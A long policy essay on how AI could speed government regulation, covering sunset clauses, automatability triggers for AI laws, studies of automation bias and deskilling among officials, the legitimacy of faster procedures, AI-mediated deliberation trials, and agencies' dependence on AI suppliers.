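The results disappointed many supporters. Gersen reports that the reviews took a lot of work and brought few clear benefits, and he cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who thought that states had abolished only trivial regulations. Twelve states gave up the reviews because of their cost, heavy lobbying, low public participation and the small number of agencies that closed, according to a survey that Underhill and Ayres cite. Texas kept its reviews, and its commission has abolished 42 of the roughly 600 agencies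 it reviewed and merged 54 others, a total of 16 per cent, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Reform Legislation Would Help Sunset Outdated Federal Programs*. This count leaves out any improvements the reviews may have made to the agencies that survived.

A study of about 60 years of state data by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt is much more favourable. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* reports that output per person was about 27 per cent higher within ten years of a state adopting sunset provisions. An effect that large is hard to believe for a change in how legislatures oversee agencies. It shrank considerably when Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good comparison, and some groups of states showed losses. The timing of the gains is more informative than their size. They tapered off after about five years, which Quandt attributes to legislatures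 clearing a backlog of low-value agencies while the remaining agencies learned how to survive a review. Tennessee's gain lasted, which the Cicero Institute's *New Research* credits to the state's unusually strict system, in which an agency's rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them.

Congress has seriously debated some temporary laws and let others expire. Legislators argued fiercely over the Patriot Act, the anti-terrorism law of 2001, before renewing most of its expiring provisions in 2006. When some lapsed in 2015, Congress reversed the lapse within days. The 1994 ban on certain assault weapons ended in 2004 despite proposals to make it permanent. Kysar (2011) argues that sunset provisions do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. A deadline can force a vote, but someone still has to collect the evidence. *New Study Explores Relationship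 Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) surveyed the field and found little research on how well temporary laws produce that evidence. AI could help write reviews of expiring laws, though agencies could use the same tools to write better defences of themselves.

A sunset clause is most dangerous when a legislature is deadlocked. With the hypothetical testing law, majorities in both chambers might want testing to continue after 2031 but disagree about which models to cover. If neither side gives way, the testing requirement expires even though most legislators wanted to keep it. Some of the benefit might remain. *After the sunset* argues that temporary laws can keep affecting behaviour that does not depend on enforcement. A developer with a working test might keep using it, but competition would give the developer a reason to stop.

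Underhill and Ayres discuss a possible remedy, the conditional sunset, in which a law expires unless an evaluation finds that it works. If the evaluation is favourable, the law can continue automatically or still need a vote. Automatic continuation protects the law from deadlock but gives the evaluators a lot of power. A test for biological weapons is also hard to evaluate because nobody can observe the attacks it prevented.

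### Review and updating in AI laws

California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under its review clause, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law every year, based on developments in technology, international standards and advice from interested groups (Governor of California, 2025). Only the legislature can adopt these updates, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

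An earlier draft of the law would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the annual recommendations, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in January 2027, as O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) note in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*.

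California thus gave up some speed to keep elected legislators in control. The computing threshold could go out of date quickly. O'Keefe and Frazier point out that newer reasoning models have weakened the link between the computing power used in training and what a model can do.

The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes early regulation, asks the White House to put sunset provisions and mandatory periodic reviews in future AI rules (*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*). It recommends modeling AI policy on the commercial human spaceflight law, which barred the FAA from setting safety rules until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. Meanwhile, companies had to warn passengers of the risks and get their consent, and the FAA could learn from actual flights. This approach is reasonable when accidents mostly harm people who accepted the risk, but it is a poor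 precedent for AI that could help someone start a pandemic, because the victims would not have consented and the first serious incident could be a catastrophe.

### Automatability triggers

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a different condition, an automatability trigger, under which a rule takes effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with it. One of them favours substantial AI regulation and the other prefers a lighter approach for now, and they present the trigger as a compromise.

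The argument for a conditional trigger starts from the cost of compliance. California estimated that initial compliance with its consumer privacy law would cost about $55 billion. A large company can absorb costs that would ruin a small one. If AI will soon make compliance cheap, a law that starts too early imposes avoidable costs and might also delay the tools that would have reduced them. But supporters of regulation have little reason to wait if they expect their opponents to block the law later as well. O'Keefe and Frazier's shorter Lawfare article, *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, describes the trigger as a trade in which supporters agree to wait and opponents agree now to a law that will start when AI has advanced further.

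Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain dangerous models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million to train and that makes an untrained person 50 per cent more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halves the cost of doing so, compared with using the internet alone. Measuring this currently takes human experts, whom small developers may not be able to afford. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce determined that an automated system existed which:

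- could tell whether the law covers a given model;
- wrongly flagged no more than 1 per cent of harmless models and missed no more than 1 per cent of dangerous ones;
- was available to every affected firm on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model;
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

All the figures are illustrative. O'Keefe and Frazier also expect the trigger to create a market for such tools, because developers would know a law was coming. Governments and donors could help by supplying data, promising to buy successful tools, or giving their makers early access to restricted models. These are forms of differential acceleration, which means speeding up uses of AI that reduce risk ahead of those that increase it.

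Someone has to judge whether the tool is good enough, but O'Keefe and Frazier admit that nothing in their sample text forces the Secretary to decide. An administration opposed to regulation could therefore delay the law for years. They suggest adding provisions to prevent this. An obvious one would be a deadline that outsiders could enforce in court.

Even a willing Secretary would struggle to verify the 1 per cent limit on missed dangers. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool meets it, officials would have to test the tool on about 300 models known to be dangerous without a miss, since 0.99 to the power of 299 is about 0.05. There may not be 300 such models, and building them would be hazardous. A limit of 10 per cent would require only 29 models but would let more dangerous ones through. If 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, a tool that just meets both the 1 per cent limit and the limit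 on false alarms will flag about ten dangerous models and ten harmless ones, so people will have to check the results.

### Costs that AI may not remove

The trigger would hardly be needed if compliance costs fell as far as the law professor Paul Ohm expects. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring them so close to zero that policymakers can treat most rules as imposing no compliance burden. He counts paperwork, legal interpretation and due diligence as part of this burden, including work that used to require human judgment, but not the changes a rule makes to a company's products or conduct. He finds that the EU's AI Act mostly demands technical documentation, data summaries, risk assessments and staff training, and argues that AI can do at least part of each.

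Ohm responds to people who doubt that AI is reliable enough for routine compliance work by arguing that, if it makes too many mistakes for that, it surely needs regulation. His argument does not cover a model that might write excellent documentation but be unable to tell whether another model could help build a weapon. The most important test would then remain expensive even though the paperwork had become cheap.

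O'Keefe and Frazier agree with Ohm that costs will fall, but think he neglects timing, since policymakers must decide what to do before that happens. They also expect more of the cost to remain than he does. AI agents cannot physically guard a data centre, some tests need human experts to probe a model, and a compulsory waiting period lasts just as long however good AI becomes. Companies also lose whatever they could have earned by using their resources elsewhere. Ohm himself lists board scrutiny and public consultation as work that AI cannot fully automate.

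Many measures that would pace AI have costs of this kind. Under Amodei's proposed waiting period, a company would lose two or three months even if the paperwork were free. Automatability triggers therefore suit rules on testing and reporting better than direct limits on the speed of AI development, which would never take effect if they had to wait until AI could remove most of their cost.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) argues that developers will have to automate compliance whatever it costs, because AI systems change too quickly for people to keep inspecting by hand. It describes an automated "Inspector" that would need complete, current and verified information about a system. Verifying information from outside suppliers without direct access to it is still an open problem. A developer might also deliberately give the tool misleading information. O'Keefe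 and Frazier propose lighter inspections for users of approved tools and would deny them to such developers, but their sample trigger does not require the tool to detect deception.

### If the danger comes first

The most serious objection to an automatability trigger is that it delays a rule about dangerous AI until AI has advanced further. O'Keefe and Frazier answer that AI too weak to automate compliance is probably less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. They concede that some risks may emerge well before compliance becomes cheap. Whether a trigger is a good idea therefore depends on whether policymakers fear acting too early more than acting too late.

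Their answer underestimates how much more reliable a compliance tool has to be than a dangerous model. Someone trying to make a weapon can keep asking a model for help, so a model that gives useful help one time in five could be a serious threat. A testing tool with that success rate is useless, and the sample trigger requires 99 per cent. If reliability improves gradually, AI could become dangerous well before it can test for the danger to that standard.

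A legislature could reduce this risk by setting a date when the law takes effect even if the trigger has not been met. O'Keefe and Frazier doubt that anyone can choose the right date in advance, but a backstop date needs less precision because it matters only if the tools are late. The legislature could also apply the law immediately to the largest developers, which can afford human experts, and use the trigger only for smaller ones. It could use SB 53's existing revenue threshold to separate the two groups. The smaller developers' models would still go untested until the tools arrived or the backstop date passed.

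## Whether faster analysis improves judgment

Even with a tool that reliably identifies dangerous models, officials still have to decide what to do about them. That takes judgment, which includes seeing what matters and weighing values and uncertainty. Accuracy is narrower. It is the share of questions with a known answer that a person or machine gets right. Knowledge is the stock of relevant facts. AI can make an agency more accurate and knowledgeable, and speed up its decisions, without improving its judgment.

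Suppose two agencies receive the same accurate, AI-written briefing on a new model. According to the briefing, the model refused 99 per cent of requests for help with a biological weapon. One agency approves the model that afternoon. An official at the other asks what happens when a user repeats a refused request, which the briefing doesn't cover. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting help at least once. The second agency orders another test before deciding, which takes longer but shows better judgment.

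Accuracy and judgment can also diverge in court. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in earlier experiments. The model followed the law more accurately than the judges. So did a group of students, whom few people would consider qualified to be judges. The paper concludes that whether this made the model a better or worse judge depends less on progress in AI than on old disputes about what judges should do.

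### Gains from AI help

AI can help officials by catching errors in the evidence, suggesting options they had not considered, or arguing against a plan they favour. Catching errors is the best supported of these uses. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff lawyers review up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, which the court can grant when the person sued doesn't respond. They have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that it should have refused in 4 per cent and awarded less in 10 per cent.

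Worledge and colleagues then built an assistant that assesses each requirement and quotes the relevant passages from the case file. When they tested it on 66 law students, the students' accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and they worked 26 per cent faster. The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they had up to ten minutes per case. Court staff may have less time and so might catch fewer.

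In *Courts of Tomorrow*, the largest study of officials, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. One received a legal assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it, another received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third took only the general course. Districts with a typical share of judges from the first group resolved 6.3 per cent more cases a year than they would have with none. Appeals fell slightly, which suggests that the extra speed did not make decisions worse, although some people who lose unfairly may be unable to afford an appeal. The study is good evidence of higher throughput, but weaker evidence on whether the judges' decisions improved.

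AI has also helped forecasters. Schoenegger and Park (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people six forecasting questions. People with a frontier model as an assistant were 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice. An assistant helped even when it was designed to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events occur. Perhaps people benefited from working through the questions with it, whatever the quality of its advice.

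The closest evidence on using AI to suggest objections comes from science. In the 2026 study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points had no counterpart in the human reviews. An official could similarly use AI to criticise a draft rule before its opponents do.

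### Finding the missing question

A trial in Colorado came closer to the situation of the two agencies. Officials there decide unemployment claims and often have to work out what else to ask the worker or the employer. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) describes a tool that Magesh, Martin and colleagues built to suggest topics and draft the questions. Eight officials worked on 200 old claims, using the tool every other week. All eight found it useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, and reviewers who did not know which questionnaires involved AI did not clearly prefer the ones that did.

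The reviewers also compared the new questions with those the state had originally sent. They preferred the AI's unedited questions in 54 per cent of comparisons and the originals in 31 per cent. Questions that officials wrote without AI during the trial did at least as well, beating the originals by 56 per cent to 26. Magesh and colleagues suggest that these officials may have been more skilled than average, or taken more care because they were in a trial and had no backlog. If the lack of a backlog explains much of the difference, more time might improve officials' questions about as much as this tool would. The tool did help two officials who said it often gave them new topics, and whose unaided questions had been weaker than their colleagues'. It ran on a small, older model, so a current one might do better.

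People have to notice that they don't know enough before they can ask for missing information. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this with 3,132 people. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong, about small details in films. In one experiment, people without AI said they didn't know 44 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for people who could consult it. In another, access to AI cut correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent, while the average confidence score rose from 30 to 76. Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones helped only partly.

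Regulation is very different from film trivia, and an official who gets a doubtful briefing can order more research. But an agency that stops admitting what it doesn't know about a new AI model will also stop ordering that research. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, sees a similar risk for ministers. AI could help them challenge their officials' advice, or it could give them superficial talking points that they become too attached to.

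### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers measure it by giving people wrong advice on purpose.

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did this with 125 caseworkers at nonprofits, who answered difficult questions about food benefits. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave reasoning problems to 1,372 participants. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product.

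| People | Correct without advice | Correct with good advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers (Gosciak and colleagues) | 38% | 73% | About 20% |
| Participants solving reasoning problems (Shaw and Nave) | Baseline | 25 points higher | 15 points lower |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not reported | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | Not reported | 82% | 46% |

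The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between how accurate they thought their chatbot was and its actual accuracy was only 0.04. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, where they cut the caseworkers' accuracy by about two thirds.

People can be prone to automation bias and still benefit from AI on average. For the caseworkers, good advice raised accuracy by 35 points and wrong advice lowered it by 18, so a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it were right more than about a third of the time (18 divided by 18 + 35). Even the worst chatbots in the experiment, which were 53 to 73 per cent accurate, added 8 points. But a regulator cannot rely on the average if the errors fall on the cases that matter most, for example if an AI adviser is right about 99 harmless models but wrong about the only dangerous one.

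The experiments may exaggerate how often officials would follow bad AI advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks that suited their work, while many of the others used online participants with little reason to care about the result. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that cadets at the US Military Academy would follow wrong AI advice on easy tasks 8.3 per cent of the time, against 18.2 per cent for the general public. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in a real hospital trial that doctors copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes.

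Professional experience therefore helps, but the radiologists and caseworkers were professionals too. A heavy workload makes matters worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites research on aviation, medicine and the military showing that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when under mental strain. The agencies with most reason to adopt AI, those with large backlogs, therefore also have the staff least likely to check its output.

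Officials can also trust AI too little. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Judges may also trust AI too little, since Dyevre (2026) concludes in *Man and Machine* that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Any argument from the doctors' results for letting the model decide alone is strongest for questions with a correct answer, such as a diagnosis, and much weaker for deciding how much risk the public should bear.

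### Writing assistants and opinions

AI can influence officials even when they reject its suggestions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about social issues, some of them with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had biased towards one side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that the topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, and that few people noticed the influence. Participants' opinions moved about half a point towards the AI's position on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Opinions shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text, and warnings about bias made little difference.

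*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation, based on interviews with 19 people who watched replays of their own writing sessions. When they wrote with an AI assistant, they spent less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. An official who writes this way may edit every sentence carefully and still never think of a question the draft omits.

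The assistants in both studies were deliberately slanted, and an ordinary model would probably have a weaker effect. However, many agencies may use the same model, so even a small bias could push them all in the same direction. Agencies that regulate AI have a further reason for caution, because they may regulate the company that made their writing assistant.

### Loss of skill

Officials who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence is a colonoscopy study, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), of experienced doctors who began using AI to find growths called adenomas. In procedures without AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma then fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. But this is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill, because the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that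 affect detection, and other measures of performance did not fall significantly.

Experiments with learners are more consistent. *Brainrot* (2026) cites a study by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 novice programmers worked with or without AI. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding bugs in it, particularly if they used AI passively. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once the help was removed. How much they had reasoned for themselves predicted their later skill better than how often they had asked for help.

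These results matter for agencies because junior staff learn to spot a bad rule partly by writing rules. If AI writes the first drafts, an agency may have good reviewers for ten years and then have nobody trained to replace them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) points out that generative AI can work out how to solve a problem as well as do the arithmetic, whereas a calculator does only the arithmetic and leaves the rest to the student. An agency could, for example, let junior staff use AI to find precedents but have them write the reasoning themselves.

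### Four drafts or forty

Suppose an official has eight hours to review drafts. She can spend two hours on each of 4 drafts or 12 minutes on each of 40. Twelve minutes is what DOGE's plan allowed for reviewing an AI-written repeal proposal. The number of serious errors she can expect to let through is

errors missed = number of drafts × share with a serious error × chance of missing it

For simplicity, assume at most one serious error per draft. If 20 per cent of drafts have one, and she misses 20 per cent of them in a two-hour review, she lets through 0.16 errors a day, or about one every six days. If she instead reviews 40 drafts of the same quality a day, at 12 minutes each, and misses 80 per cent of the errors, she lets through 6.4 a day. To get back to 0.16, only 0.5 per cent of the faster drafts could contain a serious error, one-fortieth of the original rate.

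Errors per rule is arguably the fairer measure, because 40 good rules help more people than 4. On that measure, the error rate would have to fall only to 5 per cent, a fourfold improvement. This is a reasonable standard for routine corrections, but the total number of errors matters more when a single bad rule could contribute to a catastrophe.

AI might eventually reach the stricter figure, but to confirm this with 95 per cent confidence, reviewers would have to spend 1,200 hours examining about 600 drafts and find no serious error. The remaining errors would also have to be no more harmful than before, and the same misreading of a statute would have to not recur in all 40 drafts. A higher error rate would be acceptable if drafts were easier to check. If each draft came with its evidence marked, and the official then missed only 20 per cent of errors in a 12-minute check, an error rate of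 2 per cent would be low enough.

Worledge and colleagues' research assistants needed an average of 14 minutes to check a case from the Los Angeles court, more than three times as long as the court's staff have. Six of 92 randomly chosen requests had defects that should have prevented a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements in the audit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that review becomes nominal when there is persistently more material than reviewers can handle. A person still approves every decision, but no longer has a realistic chance of finding what is wrong.

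### Conditions for better decisions

Ascher's test for drafting tasks, whether an answer is easy to check, also fits the evidence on decisions. The law students gained most on requirements that made them search many pages for a particular fact, such as the date of a debtor's last payment. The gain was less certain when they had to reason about who had owned the debt. In Pakistan, training in JudgeGPT steered judges towards improving and summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions. Judges with this training also used the tool about four times as much as those who took only the general course, so caution about its weaknesses did not deter them.

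Second opinions help if they are independent. If two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 per cent of errors will get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. In the study of scientific reviews, the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for two humans, so a second AI is a poor substitute for a second person.

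Officials should also write down their own view before seeing the AI's, so that a supervisor can see when the AI changed someone's mind and ask why. This will not make officials immune to the AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people first judged for themselves whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, yet changed their answer about a third of the time when a biased AI disagreed.

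Staff may dislike such safeguards. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research in which making people think before accepting AI advice reduced over-reliance but got lower ratings from users. Agencies should therefore not choose tools mainly by how much staff like them, especially since the Colorado officials all liked a tool that did not measurably improve their work overall.

Finally, agencies need to protect the time for review. They could set a minimum review time for each kind of draft and let the queue grow when there are too many drafts, instead of shortening every review. A longer queue leaves people unprotected for longer if the delayed rules would protect them, but it makes the shortage of reviewers visible. Agencies can test whether the minimum is long enough by occasionally adding a draft with a known error, or a briefing that omits an important question, and counting how many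 reviewers notice.

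## Whether faster procedures remain legitimate

People can reject a rule that binds them even if an official carefully reviewed every draft. Political scientists often divide the legitimacy of a decision into input, output and the procedure in between. Fritz Scharpf distinguished the first two, and Vivien Schmidt later added the third, which she called throughput.

| Part | What it covers | How speed from AI can help | How it can harm |
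|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Who takes part, and whether their views reach the people who decide | Officials can hear from more people, because software helps to read the replies | Short deadlines favour groups with paid staff |
| Procedure | Whether officials follow the law, answer objections and explain themselves | Officials have time to answer more objections | Officials may sign explanations they have not thought through |
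| Output | What the decision achieves | Protection arrives sooner | Mistakes take effect sooner |

Suppose an agency uses AI to finish a rule on testing AI models in eight months instead of four years. If the rule works, it protects people for an extra 40 months, which is a gain in output legitimacy. The effect on input legitimacy depends on where the agency saved the time. If it drafted faster but kept a 60-day comment period, the public has as long to respond as before. If it also cut the comment period to ten days, a large AI company could still reply in detail, but a charity whose board meets once a month could not.

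### Whether democracy needs time

Scheuerman (2004), in *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time*, examines how the faster pace of technology and social life affects the separation of powers. In the traditional model, legislatures debate general rules for the future, courts judge past acts, and the executive deals with present events. When life speeds up, more problems look urgent, and power moves to the executive because it can act fastest.

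The sociologist Hartmut Rosa calls the underlying problem desynchronisation. Markets and technology keep accelerating, but citizens still need time to learn about an issue, organise, hear their opponents and compromise. Agreement may take longer than it used to, because people in a diverse society share fewer assumptions. Politicians then react to changes they were supposed to steer. *High-Speed Society*, a collection that Rosa and Scheuerman edited, includes Rosa's chapter on this subject and an older essay, "The Motorized Legislator", by Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who had supported the Nazis. Schmitt described how parliaments gave officials the power to issue decrees, which were quicker to make than statutes.

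AI drafting could shift even more power from legislatures to agencies. An agency head can approve a draft alone, while a legislature still needs a majority however quickly its staff write the bill, so the same tools would speed up the agency more. Unelected officials could then decide a growing share of policy, even if each of their rules were sound.

Slow procedures can lose legitimacy too. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of American kidney transplants. In the early 2000s, critics thought that the system for allocating kidneys might treat older patients and some demographic groups unfairly. Patients, doctors and advocates took part in a public consultation that produced a ten-variable formula, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. But the process took 20 years, during which patients waited under the old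 system. Delay can also favour one side, since an AI company that opposes a rule benefits from every month in which the government fails to adopt it.

In the research proposal *SLOMODEMO*, the Aarhus political scientist Kees van Kersbergen complains that scholars of democracy and time have mostly studied participation and procedure and neglected whether governments solve problems. He also thinks Rosa's theory lacks causal and empirical precision. The theory gives no way to calculate how long a rule on AI needs to be debated, so an agency cannot use it to judge whether eight months is too short.

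Rosa's argument is strongest for the time people spend forming and exchanging opinions, and it gives no reason to protect the months a draft spends in a queue. The kidney example doesn't separate these two kinds of time, so it is hard to say how much of the 20 years a faster government could have saved without reducing deliberation.

### Public attitudes to AI in government

People object much less to AI that helps officials than to AI that replaces them. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2020 German experiment by Starke and Lünich that compared decisions made by humans, by AI, and by both together. Participants consistently considered decisions by AI alone illegitimate but were more accepting when AI supported a human.

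AI can put people off a public discussion even when it only has a supporting role. For *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed 1,850 people chosen to represent Germany's adult population. Each read about six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly attributed three of the tasks to AI and three to people, then asked respondents how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

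AI lowered people's interest by 0.30 points, from an overall average of about 4, and the quality they expected by 0.29 points. Both effects are fairly small, at about 15 and 22 per cent of a standard deviation. People especially disliked AI for summarising, organising arguments and combining opinions. These are the jobs researchers most often recommend AI for, and they make up much of what comment-analysis tools do. People minded AI fact-checkers no more than human ones.

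The penalty disappeared among people who saw large benefits or few risks in AI. So if an AI regulator runs its consultation with AI, the people most worried about AI are the most likely to stay away, and the responses will understate public concern. However, the respondents were judging descriptions, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that people might view AI more favorably once they have used it.

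One experiment in which people did use an AI tool had a more encouraging result. Fulay (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent, the willingness of people who don't get their way to accept a decision as fair. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of a policy issue, and an interactive display showed these experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants saw decisions go against their stated preferences. Exploring the display made them rate the decisions as more legitimate and improved their understanding of other people's views.

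That finding concerns perceived legitimacy, and a government that had ignored its critics could use the same display to calm them. The finding would be evidence of a better procedure only if the experiences people described had a real chance of changing the decision.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind built for groups of real people. It works in five steps.

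1. Four or five participants each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model writes a number of statements that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank these statements, and the system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes in an election.
4. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
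5. The system uses the criticisms to write new versions, which the participants rank again before choosing between the first winner and the revised one.

The original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), had 5,734 participants. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased than those of human mediators, and about 56 per cent preferred them. The machine wrote a statement in seconds, while a person took several minutes. Groups were less divided after the discussion. In the first round the machine weighted majority and minority views in proportion to the number of people who held them, but in the second it gave minority views extra weight. Tessler and colleagues, several of whom built the machine, think a designer could adjust the voting rule to suit different ideas of fairness.

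Real participants can reject what the simulated voters choose in the third step, so this use of prediction is much safer than replacing a consultation with a simulation.

Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. The paper also concludes that participants' approval is too weak a test, because people need to be able to trace how the system represented them and to challenge it. Suppose five people disagree about licensing AI models, and the machine produces the statement "AI should be safe without holding back useful innovation". All five might approve it, but a regulator would still not know whether to require a licence.

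The study also tested only part of a citizens' assembly. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), the researchers' virtual assembly of a representative British sample left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony, and each question took about 15 minutes. People may need much longer to form a view on an unfamiliar subject such as frontier model testing.

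Faster mediation saves a limited amount of time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. If a human mediator needed five minutes for each of the two statements, a round that takes 15 minutes with the machine would take about 25. The round would be about 1.7 times as fast with the machine, even though the machine writes statements dozens of times faster. Its larger advantage is that it can serve thousands of groups at once.

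Other tools help people talk to each other without proposing what they should agree on. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a study in which a language model suggested more considerate wordings to Americans arguing about politics. Mutual understanding improved, and the participants' policy views did not shift. Such a tool poses less risk to the independence of people's opinions, but it doesn't give officials a summary to act on.

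### A trial in Camden

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London borough of Camden and the think tank Demos tried AI-aided deliberation on a real policy, adult social care (Camden Council, *Who Cares?*, 2026). More than 1,200 residents answered an open question online, taking 11 minutes on average. A panel of 41 residents then heard from experts and proposed actions. Over 550 people commented on the results, and 30 of the panel returned to agree on what they expected from the council, the government and others.

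The AI tools contributed less than planned.

- The survey platform could predict how residents would vote on one another's ideas. The council did not use these predictions, because it had technical questions that the supplier had not resolved.
- A discussion platform called PSi was supposed to reduce the need for facilitators, but it still needed some, and staff had to check its AI analysis by hand. The panel used it to sift 71 ideas in ten-minute rounds, an exercise that the council thought "lacked sufficient rigor".
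- Very few panellists used KnowMore, a generative AI tool that answered questions from a fixed set of trusted documents.

Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports that some groups without a facilitator sat in silence at first, although at least 83 per cent of participants felt able to share their ideas.

For the last phase, the panel used only Zoom video calls and spent 12 hours on learning, discussion and redrafting. Its five sets of expectations won between 83 and 97 per cent support, above the 73 per cent the panel had chosen as its threshold for consensus. If all 30 members attended throughout, they spent a combined 360 hours on this phase, compared with about 220 hours for all 1,200 people in the first.

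The project did improve input, since 59 per cent of the first group had never taken part in a council decision. But AI probably contributed little to this, because the council had also advertised on bus shelters, offered a £1,000 prize draw and worked with community groups. The trial suggests that a regulator planning a quick AI-run consultation should budget for facilitators and several evenings of people's time, although a single trial with immature tools doesn't show that better ones would fail.

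### Dependence on AI suppliers

Agencies that regulate AI companies may need those companies' models to do their work. The US Department of Transportation chose Google's Gemini to draft safety rules, and an agency writing rules for frontier AI could easily use a model made by a company the rules will bind. The company might slant the model's advice, deliberately or not. It could also raise the price, change the model or restrict its use. An agency that could not meet its deadlines without the model would have a reason to regulate its maker more leniently.

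The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows how much power each side can have. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), citing the court's opinion, reports that on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and that he declared Claude a supply chain risk on 3 March after the company refused. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

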